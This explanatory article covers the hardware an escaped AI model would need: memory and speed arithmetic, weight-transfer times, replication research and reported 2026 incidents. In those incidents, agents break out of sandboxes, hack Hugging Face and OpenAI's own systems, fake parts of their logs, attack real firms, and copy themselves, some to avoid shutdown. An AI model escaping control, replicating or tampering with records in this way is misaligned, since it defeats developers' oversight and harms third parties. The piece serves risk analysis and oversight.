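# Where an escaped AI model could run: hardware, limits and points of control

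## What does it mean for a rogue AI to run somewhere?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and of any other person or organisation. Like all software, it runs on physical machines. A model that escaped from the company that built it would need chips with enough memory to hold it, electricity to run them, and a network connection if it was to affect anything beyond the place where it ran. Every such machine has an owner, and somebody pays for its power. Where an escaped model could run, and who could stop it there, are therefore fairly practical questions about hardware, separate from the question of why a model might go rogue.

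The subject was mostly theoretical until July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Headlines have since used "rogue AI" often for events in which, as far as anyone has shown, the model itself never left its developer's computers. Knowing what a running model consists of helps explain how an AI can break into another company's systems while the model stays where it is.

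### Weights, harness and the machines they run on

A large language model is physically a file of numbers called parameters, and the whole file is called its weights. Developers count parameters in billions, so a "27B" model has 27 billion of them. Training sets their values. Running the finished model is called inference. A computer takes in text, does a great deal of arithmetic with the weights, and produces the next token, a unit of text about three-quarters of an English word long. It then repeats the arithmetic for the token after that. Anyone with the weights and a big enough machine can do this without the developer's permission, and the file has no built-in way of reporting where it is.

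Weights on their own only turn text into more text. To act, a model needs a harness, a program that connects it to tools, and the two together make an agent. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual loop, calling the harness "scaffolding". The harness sends the model a goal and a list of available actions, and the model writes which action to take. The harness carries out that action, for example by running a command or loading a web page, adds the result to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model for the next step.

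The harness and the model's weights can sit on different machines, thousands of kilometres apart. Claude Code, a programming agent, works this way. According to Anthropic, which makes it, the program runs on the user's computer and sends data over the network to reach the model. When Claude Code edits files on a laptop, only the harness is running there. The weights stay on specialised chips in a data centre, and the laptop never holds a copy. If Anthropic stopped serving the model or closed the user's account, the harness's next request would get no useful answer and the agent would stop, even though nobody had touched the laptop.

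By contrast, in November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison wrote about running Qwen 3.8, a 27B model, on his own laptop. Qwen 3.8 is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Here both halves are on one machine, so the laptop would keep producing tokens even if the model's developer took down the download page or went out of business.

If an AI agent's weights stay with its developer, the developer can shut the agent down, but it can't shut down a copy running on other hardware. Jeffrey Ladish, director of the AI safety group Palisade Research, argues in remarks that appear in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that the world is fast approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. The developer's inability to shut down such copies follows from how weights work, but the claim that nobody could is much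 stronger. Whether it holds depends on how many suitable computers there are, who runs them, and how soon those people would notice. Ladish was speaking about Palisade's own replication tests, and one critic told reporters that the test environments were "like soft jelly".

In an intermediate case, an agent could start its harness on a stranger's machine and keep calling the developer's model from there. To the machine's owner, the AI would appear to be running on that machine. The developer could still shut it down if someone identified the account sending the requests.

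### Sourbut's four types of rogue activity

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Oliver Sourbut, October 2026) proposes splitting "rogue AI" into four kinds of activity: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Sourbut worries that people who lump them together talk past each other, then overreact to some events and underreact to others.

Breaking in means getting unauthorised access to someone else's system, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do this every day, and Sourbut puts the damage at trillions of dollars a year, but he calls it largely manageable because defenders keep finding and patching the holes. Breaking out means getting past the limits of the environment in which the developer has placed the agent, such as a sealed test machine. An agent can break in without breaking out. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach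 us* reviewed the cases that were public at the time. All of them happened during tests of hacking ability, and only the Hugging Face attack involved breaking out.

In a full escape, the model's weights run on hardware that the developer doesn't control. In insider infiltration, an AI system with a legitimate place inside an organisation works against it, much like a disloyal employee. Sourbut says that breaking in and breaking out have already happened, while full escape and insider infiltration are hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

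Of the four, only full escape needs hardware of its own. An agent that breaks into a hospital or a software company can do all of its damage while its weights stay in the developer's data centre. The same is true of an agent that breaks out, because it gets past the barrier around its harness and network access while inference continues on the same machines. An insider runs on machines that the organisation has already given it. A model able to misuse a leading laboratory's own chips would have better hardware there than almost anywhere it could escape to, which is a reason not to treat escape as the worst case by default.

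One kind of activity can lead to another. An escaped copy might run on hacked machines, so a model that is good at breaking in has more possible hosts. An agent that has broken out may also have taken its weights with it. The essay *…but have the weights left the server?* asked OpenAI about this after the Hugging Face attack. It considered a hidden copy unlikely, but wanted OpenAI to show that there wasn't one.

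Some experts object to the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the OpenAI agent had done what its testers asked and had cheated along the way. This seems a reasonable point about motive, but the definition at the top of this section concerns control. An agent inside another company's servers without anyone's authorisation is out of control in that sense, whatever prompted it to act. A copy's motive also makes no difference to the hardware it needs, including memory.

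### Autonomous replication and adaptation

Researchers were asking whether a model could keep itself going on other people's hardware well before any of this. The usual term, "autonomous replication and adaptation" or ARA, comes from the 2023 report by Kinniment and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. On their definition, a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

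- earn an income, whether from honest freelance jobs or from crime online
- turn that income, or anything else it has, into more computing power
- install its own weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself
- recognise that a strategy is failing and switch to another

METR's list deliberately leaves out escaping from the developer's data centre. Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone had leaked or stolen the weights, since the model would then have no need to break out. Whoever took the weights could also train the model further to strengthen the listed abilities. RepliBench, a later set of tests from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), splits replication into four component abilities, one of which is obtaining the weights from a controlled environment. The others include deploying on new systems and acquiring money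 or computing power. A model could therefore do well by METR's definition but badly on RepliBench. METR's definition fits open-weight models better, because anyone can download their weights.

METR also tested four agents, three running on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude 1.3, on twelve tasks chosen to be easier than real replication. In one task, the agent received a cloud account and had to install GPT-J, a small open-weight model, on a rented server. The agents managed only the easiest tasks, and METR judged them far from capable of ARA. Kinniment and colleagues warned that this result offered little assurance about the next generation of models, and it is now mostly of historical interest. Palisade has since shown agents hacking vulnerable test machines, copying their weights across and starting working replicas, as Live Science reports in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely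 theoretical,' study finds*.

The reason for caring about replication has held up better. Kinniment and colleagues argued that once a system can replicate, anyone assessing it has to consider what it could do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. Each copy would need a machine. A test of ability can show that a model knows how to install itself on a server, but not how many suitable servers there are or how long it could stay on one.

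### Three ways a model could end up loose

The answer also depends on which model is loose and how it got there. Three cases behave differently enough to keep apart.

The first is a proprietary model, such as Claude or GPT-6, that thieves have stolen or that has copied itself out. These are the most capable models, and their developers guard the weights, so the hard step is getting the weights out. Only the developer and its partners should be running such a model, so defenders can treat a copy found anywhere else as evidence of theft.

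An open-weight model acting on its own doesn't need to have its weights stolen. Its developer never had a way to shut it down, and a copy on a rented server looks much like the copies that ordinary customers run on neighboring servers. The hard part is getting a machine, because the model has to find money and accounts without help. METR's agents in 2023 often failed even to open an email account. Current models are far more able, but identity checks and payments remain obstacles of a different kind from programming problems.

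In the remaining case, a person sets an open-weight model loose. That person can supply the machine, the money and the accounts, tell the model to keep itself running, and then lose control of it or walk away. This removes most of the obstacles a model would face alone. This case also overlaps with ordinary crime. The experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar hacking techniques than about an AI running wild. An agent doesn't count as rogue while the criminal can still stop it. But it needs the same hardware either way, so evidence about what criminals manage to run, and for how long, is relevant to rogue AI too.

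### What any host must supply

In every case, a machine that hosts a copy of the weights needs memory, processing speed, power, a network connection, and time before someone notices.

Insufficient memory is usually the first thing that rules a machine out. The chip needs quick access to the weights for every token, so many devices that could store a model on disk could never usefully run it. For this reason, data-centre GPUs (specialised chips such as Nvidia's A100 and H100) carry tens to hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory. Quantisation, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits, shrinks a model with some loss of quality, and is a large part of why a 27B model can fit on a laptop.

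Speed matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because agents process a lot of text. One of METR's test runs took more than a hundred actions across more than a dozen subtasks, and the model has to take account of the history so far at each step. At one token per second, a 500-word page takes about eleven minutes to write. A copy that slow is still running and might be adequate for some purposes, but it would be a poor hacker and would struggle to earn enough to cover its running costs.

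A rogue AI needs electricity to run, which is easy to overlook because most computers are already plugged in. One H100 can draw around 700 watts, and a server with eight of them needs roughly ten kilowatts, which is more than the wiring in many homes can supply on top of normal use. People can also intervene by cutting the power, which doesn't require understanding the software.

An escaped model needs a network connection first to transfer its weights and then to act on other systems. The weights are large, and transferring 50 gigabytes takes over an hour on a 100-megabit home line. After that, a low-bandwidth connection can be enough, since the traffic between a model and its harness is mostly text. Without any connection, a copy could keep running but could not reach any other system.

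Unlike the other factors, the time before someone notices a rogue AI depends on people. A rented server lasts until the bill goes unpaid or the provider closes the account, and a hacked one until its owner notices that it has slowed down and looks into why. Even a leading laboratory can be slow to spot trouble on its own systems. *…but have the weights left the server?* points out that OpenAI took days to notice its agents' escape, and Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do. A householder or a small hosting company knows far less about what to look for. But the machines with the most memory and speed are expensive, and their owners tend to bill by the hour and monitor how customers use them. A forgotten computer in a spare room might go unchecked for months,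 but it could hold only a small model.

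## Has a model ever escaped onto other hardware?

As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a model's weights escaping their developer and running on someone else's hardware. AI agents broke into other companies' systems several times in 2026, but their weights apparently stayed where they were. In laboratory tests, models have made working copies of themselves on machines that researchers gave them.

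### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. Two models took part in the break-in: a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and a research model of similar size, never intended for release, which did most of the hacking.

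No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and agents stuck on impossible ones looked for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they expected an automatic scorer to check whether they had found each answer honestly. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the attack did not help them.

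OpenAI wrote in its August 2026 technical report that the agents reached the public internet on July 8 and were inside Hugging Face's production systems from July 11 to July 13. They ran code on 41 of the server workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack.

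Code that the agents had written was therefore running on hardware outside OpenAI's control, but it only carried out instructions and sent back results. It was not a copy of the model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the best clue to where the weights were. It describes a sandbox as a computer that executes a model's actions, which implies that the model itself was running on other machines under OpenAI's control.

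The course of the attack is consistent with this. Many of the agents' runs ended at about the same moment early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and by that morning all of the central coordinators it had identified were gone. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, which METR attributes partly to the runs ending and partly to the agents' failure to learn anything useful about the scorer. A copy of the model on Hugging Face's servers would not have depended on OpenAI's runs. OpenAI has not reported that any model weights left its systems.

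### July 19: inside OpenAI's own systems

A break-in at OpenAI is more relevant to escape than one at Hugging Face, because an agent looking for OpenAI's weights would have had to search OpenAI. OpenAI says that agents returned to its internal networks from July 13. On July 19 they gained full administrator access to a cluster, a group of linked machines, that supported the company's virtual computers for research.

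OpenAI describes two separate test runs that day. In one, agents took control of the machine hosting their sandbox and then moved to connected machines. In the other, agents running on a different unreleased model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. They also obtained credentials for the cloud services that OpenAI uses to store secrets and manage access, and they made changes that may have exposed a small part of its internal infrastructure to the internet. A security alert that day started the investigation that linked OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face on July 20.

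Inference again seems to have stayed on hardware that OpenAI controlled, and OpenAI again has not reported that weights left. It is unclear from OpenAI's description of the episode whether those credentials could have given access to the storage that holds the weights.

The clean-up suggests that a developer can find it hard to account for every copy of a model, even on its own systems. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work that used this family of research models and had locked down the weights. They then found another checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) from the same family, which had been getting little traffic, and shut it down on July 29.

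### The incidents that Anthropic found

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did and how it reasoned) from hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access. That search missed some transcripts, and in August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

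In all four, the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude did not have to break out of anything to reach these targets:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
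- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.
- An internal research model got into the accounts of unrelated third parties, and stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

Each run used one instance of Claude and lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic's summary of the incidents doesn't mention Claude's weights being moved, and they would ordinarily have been on the servers that run Claude. The fifteen systems that installed the package ran a program Claude had written, which can run on a machine with too little memory to host a model.

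Anthropic also says Claude never pursued anything beyond the exercise and never tried to hide what it had done. That makes a secret copy less likely, but the claim rests partly on reading the models' reasoning, and Anthropic has already revised one such reading. In July it said Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

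One detail of the Mythos 5 incident bears on how a model might get hardware. Claude needed a phone number to open an email account, and tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for one. That failed, but it eventually got an account without a phone number. METR's agents often got stuck at this point in 2023, so this step is evidently easier than it was.

Other tests went wrong in similar ways. TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* reported in August that a Meta model had attacked another company's infrastructure after a configuration mistake, and that an outside firm, Irregular, had been testing models for both Meta and Anthropic. The same month, according to Transformer, UK AISI said that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had engaged in potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations during its tests, including trying to trick people into adding malware to an open-source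 project. None of this required moving the models' weights to other hardware. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI still ranks the Hugging Face intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind it has found from its models.

### Should developers have to show that no copy was made?

The essay *…but have the weights left the server?* argues that AI companies should answer that question after every escape from a sandbox. Its author didn't raise it right after the Hugging Face attack, partly for fear of seeming alarmist, and now regrets that. The argument is mostly about precedent. If everyone accepts "probably fine" when a copy is unlikely, they will get used to accepting it when a copy is more likely. Other safety-critical industries have to make a detailed case for failure rates of around one in a million. The essay concedes that AI companies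 generally can't do this, but says they should give independent experts as much evidence as possible that no copy is at large.

Finding no evidence of a copy is strong evidence that none exists only if the search would probably have found one. Suppose the chance that an agent made a copy is p, and that an investigation would find such a copy with probability d. If the investigation finds nothing, the remaining chance that a copy exists is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). If p is 1%, to use an illustrative figure, an investigation with an even chance of finding a copy lowers the chance that one exists only to about 0.5%, while one that would find 99% of copies lowers it to about one in ten thousand. Lowering it to about one in a million would require an investigation that finds 99.99% of copies.

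For the OpenAI incidents, d is hard to estimate, but on the public evidence it is clearly below 99.99%. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. Agents in training had gained unauthorised internet access by May 26, so a complete search would have to cover the nearly eight weeks before the July 19 alert. METR looked almost entirely at July 7 to 13, and its agreement with OpenAI excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's systems and the overall extent of the security breach.

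METR's records also lacked a small fraction of the agents' activity. In about 7% of the transcripts it examined, agents had faked part of the record of their own actions. METR found only small-scale faking but could not rule out having missed more. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs.

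There are decent reasons to think p is small. The agents were trying to pass a test, and METR saw no sign that they cared much about keeping themselves running. Some volunteered for experiments that crashed or ended their own runs, because the results might help the group. Model weights are also large. One private file the agents downloaded was 731 megabytes, and even a 27B model stored at four bits per parameter is nearly twenty times as large. A leading model would probably be much bigger still, so moving one out should show up in network records, provided the records are complete and somebody checks them.

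The developers' statements address this question only indirectly. Anthropic's assurances are about how Claude behaved. When other AI executives called for more information in July, OpenAI said it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish what it learned (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). It did publish a report, and the security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings. OpenAI (2026) said in late July that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. In August it promised further controls on access to weights generally. Securing the original weights makes later theft harder, but it doesn't let outsiders determine whether an agent had already taken a copy.

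Demanding proof after every incident would have drawbacks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes METR's view that a full investigation of an agent's behaviour and its causes could take weeks or months. While writing its report, METR also worried that it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in next time. Companies may stop disclosing incidents if disclosure is voluntary and burdensome. A commenter on the essay suggests making independent forensic access a legal condition of operating at this scale.

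In the meantime, it seems workable to demand only that the developer say whether any of the agents could have reached the stored weights, and whether complete traffic records for the whole period rule out a transfer large enough to be a copy. An outside expert could check both answers without the developer publishing any transcripts.

### The Fudan copying tests

Models have copied themselves in experiments. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 AI systems at Fudan University in Shanghai and found that 11 could copy themselves. Each system combined a model with the same general-purpose harness. The researchers mainly chose open-weight models, because an agent whose weights stay on its developer's servers can copy only its harness. They told each system to replicate itself, gave it no procedure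 to follow, and did not help. They repeated the test ten times for each system, resetting everything each time.

To succeed, a system had to produce a separate running copy of its weights and harness that responded to queries and could keep going if the original stopped. The smallest models that managed it had about 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer. In the examples Pan and colleagues give, the success rate rose with model size, from 10% of attempts at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. In further trials, some systems copied themselves without being told to after discovering that people planned to shut them down. Some also coped with a target machine that lacked software or disk space.

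The tests provide much less evidence about where a copy could run. Pan and colleagues define self-replication as a model making a copy of itself "on a target device which it has access to", and they supplied the device. It was a container, a walled-off part of a computer that behaves much like a separate machine. The whole experiment took place on one physical server, so the weights never reached different hardware. The researchers also provided the memory and electricity, and no suspicious owner was trying to find and delete the copy.

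An escaped model would have to get a machine and then install itself there, so its chance of success is the product of the two probabilities. The Fudan tests measured the probability of installation. If a model got a suitable machine in 1% of attempts and then installed itself 70% of the time, it would succeed in 0.7% of attempts, and perfect installation would raise that only to 1%. The newest models in the study date from January 2025, and their successors are probably better at installing software, so the chance of getting a machine now matters more. Palisade's later replication tests also required agents to break into the target machine, but Palisade had set up those machines too.

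## How much hardware does one copy need?

The less hardware an escaped model needs, the more easily it could find a machine to run on. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but that a cluster of only a few can then run it. The hardware needed ranges from a gaming PC for a small open-weight model to one or more data-centre servers for the largest ones. A few multiplications are enough to work out where a given model falls in that range.

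### Memory for the weights and the text

A model's weights need memory equal to the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Developers commonly release models with 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Quantisation reduces this to one byte (8 bits) or half a byte (4 bits). A 27B model therefore needs 27 × 2 = 54 GB at 16 bits and 27 × 0.5 = 13.5 GB at 4 bits. Real 4-bit files are slightly larger because they also store scaling factors and usually keep some parts of the model at higher precision. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses an average of 0.54 bytes per parameter, which gives 14.6 GB.

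The text that the model is working on needs memory too. For every token, the model stores some intermediate results so that it doesn't have to work them out again when it produces the next one. Engineers call this store the key-value cache, and it grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI adds about 2 GB for the software that operates the chip, so the whole sum is:

memory = weights + cache + overhead

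The size of the cache varies a lot between designs. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 256 kilobytes per token for IBM's 30B Granite 4.1 and 64 kilobytes for Alibaba's 27B Qwen models, in which only 16 of the 64 layers keep a record of every token. The difference matters for agents because real programming sessions can run past 100,000 tokens, according to gu-log's report on a new hardware benchmark, *Artificial Analysis Launches AA-AgentPerf* (2026). At 100,000 tokens, the cache takes about 26 GB for Granite and 6.6 GB for Qwen.

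A 27B Qwen model at 4 bits, with 100,000 tokens of text, needs 14.6 + 6.6 + 2.1 = 23.3 GB, which just fits on a 24 GB gaming card. At 16 bits, the same model and text need about 63 GB, which requires a data-centre GPU or a computer with a lot of ordinary memory. Palisade's replication study, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), ran a 27B Qwen model on one 80 GB A100.

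The largest model that Palisade copied, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, has 122 billion parameters. Its weights take up 244 GB at 16 bits per parameter, 122 GB at 8 bits and 61 GB at 4 bits. Palisade ran it on two H100s with 160 GB of memory between them, so the weights must have been stored at about 8 bits or fewer. At 16 bits, the model would have needed four H100s.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B is a mixture-of-experts model, as nearly all of the largest open-weight models now are. Most of its layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The "A10B" in the name means that only 10 billion of the 122 billion parameters are active for any one token. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. According to the description published with it, the model has 2.8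 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Its router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, and two more experts are always in use.

A mixture-of-experts design reduces arithmetic but not memory. The router selects experts separately for each token, and its choices can't be known in advance, so all the experts have to be quickly accessible. Kimi K3 uses fewer than 4% of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, but a machine needs room for all of them.

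Barnett puts the weights of the top open-weight models at around 1 TB, which would require at least thirteen 80 GB chips. The largest models already exceed that. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, lists Kimi K3's weights at 1.56 TB, which would require twenty such chips, not counting the memory needed to process text. Newer chips hold more. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 141 GB for Nvidia's H200 and 180 GB for its B200, so twelve H200s or nine B200s could hold Kimi K3's weights.

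Working installations need more than these minimums. vLLM's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, covers a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. It allows about a fifth more memory than the weights occupy, then rounds up the number of chips because the program can divide the model only into certain numbers of equal parts. The 16-bit weights take 4.9 TB and need 48 H200s. The 8-bit weights take 2.5 TB and need 32, and the 4-bit weights take 1.45 TB and need 16, although eleven could hold the weights alone. Eight of the newer B300 chips, with 268 GB each, are enough for the 4-bit version and fit in a single server.

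One copy of a leading open-weight model needs a machine that few organisations outside the computing industry own, but it doesn't need a whole data centre.

### How big are Claude and GPT?

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the parameter counts of their leading models, so outsiders have to estimate them. In April 2026 Bojie Li of Pine AI, a company that makes an AI assistant, tried to do this from the number of facts a model can recall. Li reasoned that better training can make a model more skilful without making it bigger, but each additional fact has to be stored in the parameters. Li measured recall in 89 open-weight models of known size, fitted a relationship between recall and size, and used it to estimate the size of proprietary models.

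Thompson, who maintains a table of model sizes, reports that the method gives about 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would take about 4.9 TB of memory, or 61 chips with 80 GB each. Across the interval, it would take between 20 and 180 chips. Li's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5.3 trillion parameters, or about 2.7 TB at the same precision.

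These estimates are loose. If a company trained its model on more reference material, or repeated that material more often, the model would recall more facts at the same size, and the method would overestimate its parameter count. The estimates also predate OpenAI's GPT-6. Still, even the low end of the interval for GPT-5.5 is slightly above Kimi K3's parameter count, so it seems reasonable to assume that a stolen frontier model would need at least as much memory as the largest open-weight ones.

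Leading models have sometimes become smaller. Epoch AI lists the original GPT-4, from 2023, at 1.8 trillion parameters. Its *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimated about 200 billion for GPT-4o, perhaps wrong by a factor of two, and about 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Epoch based these estimates partly on the models' speed and price, since bigger models are slower and more expensive to run. If all these figures are roughly right, the leading models shrank several-fold and then grew well past their earlier size. Developers can evidently make a capable model smaller when they want to serve it cheaply, so it is unsafe to assume that the next one will be too big to move.

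### The speed limit for one stream of text

A machine with enough memory may still be too slow. To produce each new token, the chip has to read all the active weights and the cache from memory, as Srivastava, Modi and colleagues explain in a guide for the cloud company DigitalOcean. For a single stream of text, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. That gives a rough ceiling:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

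SemiAnalysis lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 TB per second. Running a 27B model at 16 bits requires reading 54 GB per token, so one H100 can produce at most 3,350 ÷ 54 = 62 tokens per second. At 4 bits, the H100 reads only 13.5 GB per token, which raises the maximum to about 250 tokens per second.

An ordinary desktop computer with no graphics card and two channels of fast modern memory has a memory bandwidth of about 100 GB per second. With the 4-bit model, it can generate at most 100 ÷ 13.5 = 7.4 tokens per second. At that rate, a 500-word page would take a minute and a half, compared with under three seconds on the H100. In a long session with 100,000 tokens in the cache, the desktop has to read another 6.6 GB for each token, which slows it to 5 tokens per second. TV boxes and similar gadgets are slower still.

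Mixture-of-experts models run much faster on ordinary computers, provided they fit in memory. Palisade also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits the model takes up about 17.5 GB, but generating a token requires reading only 1.5 GB, so the same desktop could in theory produce 67 tokens per second. That is nine times the 27B model's theoretical maximum, with slightly more memory needed.

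The formula also shows how slowly a model would run from a disk. Anyone can buy a drive that stores all 1.56 TB of Kimi K3, but each token uses 104 billion parameters, or about 52 GB at 4 bits, and a fast solid-state drive reads perhaps 7 GB per second. A computer that read those parameters from the drive would take around seven seconds per token and well over an hour per page.

Actual speeds usually fall short of the ceiling because no chip reads its memory at the full rate all the time, and chips that share a model also have to wait for one another. A small "draft" component, which many recent models in Raschka's gallery include, can raise speeds above the ceiling by predicting several tokens ahead. The main model then checks all the predictions in one reading of the weights, so when they are good, the machine produces several tokens per reading instead of one.

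### Reading takes arithmetic

Agents read much more than they write. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the new benchmark, notes that an agent often outputs only a few hundred tokens per turn, while tool results greatly lengthen the text. The chip can process many input tokens in one pass over the weights, so reading speed is limited by the chip's arithmetic speed rather than its memory bandwidth.

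A model does roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. A 27B model therefore needs about 27 billion × 2 × 100,000 = 5.4 quadrillion operations to read 100,000 tokens. An H100 can do nearly a quadrillion a second at its rated speed, so it would take about six seconds. A desktop processor that does a trillion a second would take an hour and a half. If the machine keeps its cache between turns, it processes each piece of text only once, but an agent that opens large files or web pages keeps adding new text. On a machine without a graphics card, waiting for the model to read may be more of a nuisance than waiting for it to write.

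### Why large clusters are cheaper per token

Reading the weights for only one stream of text is wasteful. If twenty users send requests at the same time, the chip can read each weight once and use it for all twenty. GPUs work best when they serve many clients at once, according to a Tom's Hardware article on an inference benchmark.

One H100 running the 4-bit 27B model can produce more than ten times as much text with twenty sessions as with one, for the same rent and nearly the same electricity. If each session holds 10,000 tokens of text, the chip must read 13.5 GB of weights and about 0.7 GB of cache for each token in a single session, which limits it to 237 tokens per second. Twenty sessions share the same read of the weights but need 13.1 GB of cache between them, so the chip can make 126 passes per second. Each pass produces one token for every session, so each user waits about twice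 as long, but the total rises to about 2,500 tokens per second.

Mixture-of-experts models need even more simultaneous users to run efficiently. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so about 98% of them are idle when it generates a single stream of text. It must process 56 tokens at once for each expert to receive one on average, and thousands for each to receive enough to make reading its weights worthwhile. A company with a large cluster and many customers can process that many at once.

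An escaped copy of a large model would have to pay for as much memory as a commercially hosted copy, but it might have only its own work to do. If it had to sell services to pay its rent, its cost per token would be many times higher than its competitors'. It could narrow the gap by running many agents on one set of weights, each agent with its own harness and cache. One copy on one server could therefore do the work of dozens of agents, so counting copies of the weights would understate how much activity they could support.

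### Moving the weights

A file's transfer time is its size in bits, which is eight times its size in bytes, divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, a typical home speed, and about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre.

| Model | Weights | 80 GB chips to hold them | Transfer at 100 Mbit/s | Transfer at 10 Gbit/s |
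|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 1 | 18 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 27B at 16 bits | 54 GB | 1 | 1.2 hours | 43 seconds |
| 122B at 8 bits | 122 GB | 2 | 2.7 hours | 1.6 minutes |
| Kimi K3 (about 4 bits) | 1.56 TB | 20 | 35 hours | 21 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 at 4 bits, if it has 9.7T parameters | 4.9 TB | 61 | 4.5 days | 65 minutes |

These times assume that the connection runs at full speed throughout. Many home lines send data far more slowly than they receive it, so copying a model out of a house can take several times as long as copying it in. A home line would be a serious obstacle to copying the largest models, but a home couldn't run them anyway. Even a very large model takes only about an hour to copy between two data centres. That leaves defenders little time to react, unless the network limits or flags transfers that big.

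### A given level of ability needs less hardware each year

These figures are for particular models. The hardware needed for a given level of ability has fallen quickly because newer small models match older large ones. Epoch AI measured this in August 2025. As of late November 2026, *Open-weight models*, its running list of such work, included no newer measurement for consumer hardware.

Epoch measured how long it takes for a model that fits on one top gaming card to match the best model of any kind. It calculated that the largest model that would fit at 4 bits had about 27 billion parameters on an RTX 4090 with 24 GB, and about 40 billion on an RTX 5090 with 32 GB. It then fitted one trend line to the scores of the best open-weight models under that size and another to the frontier's scores, and measured the average gap between the lines in months. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond,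 a set of graduate-level science questions, and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It was 6.3 months on a combined index from Artificial Analysis. The longest lag was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

The RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500 at the time. Taken at face value, the result means that a machine an ordinary person could buy was running a model about as good as the world's best from a year or less earlier. Epoch cautions that small open-weight models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The longer gap on LM Arena is consistent with this, although votes between chatbot answers are also a poor test of an agent's work.

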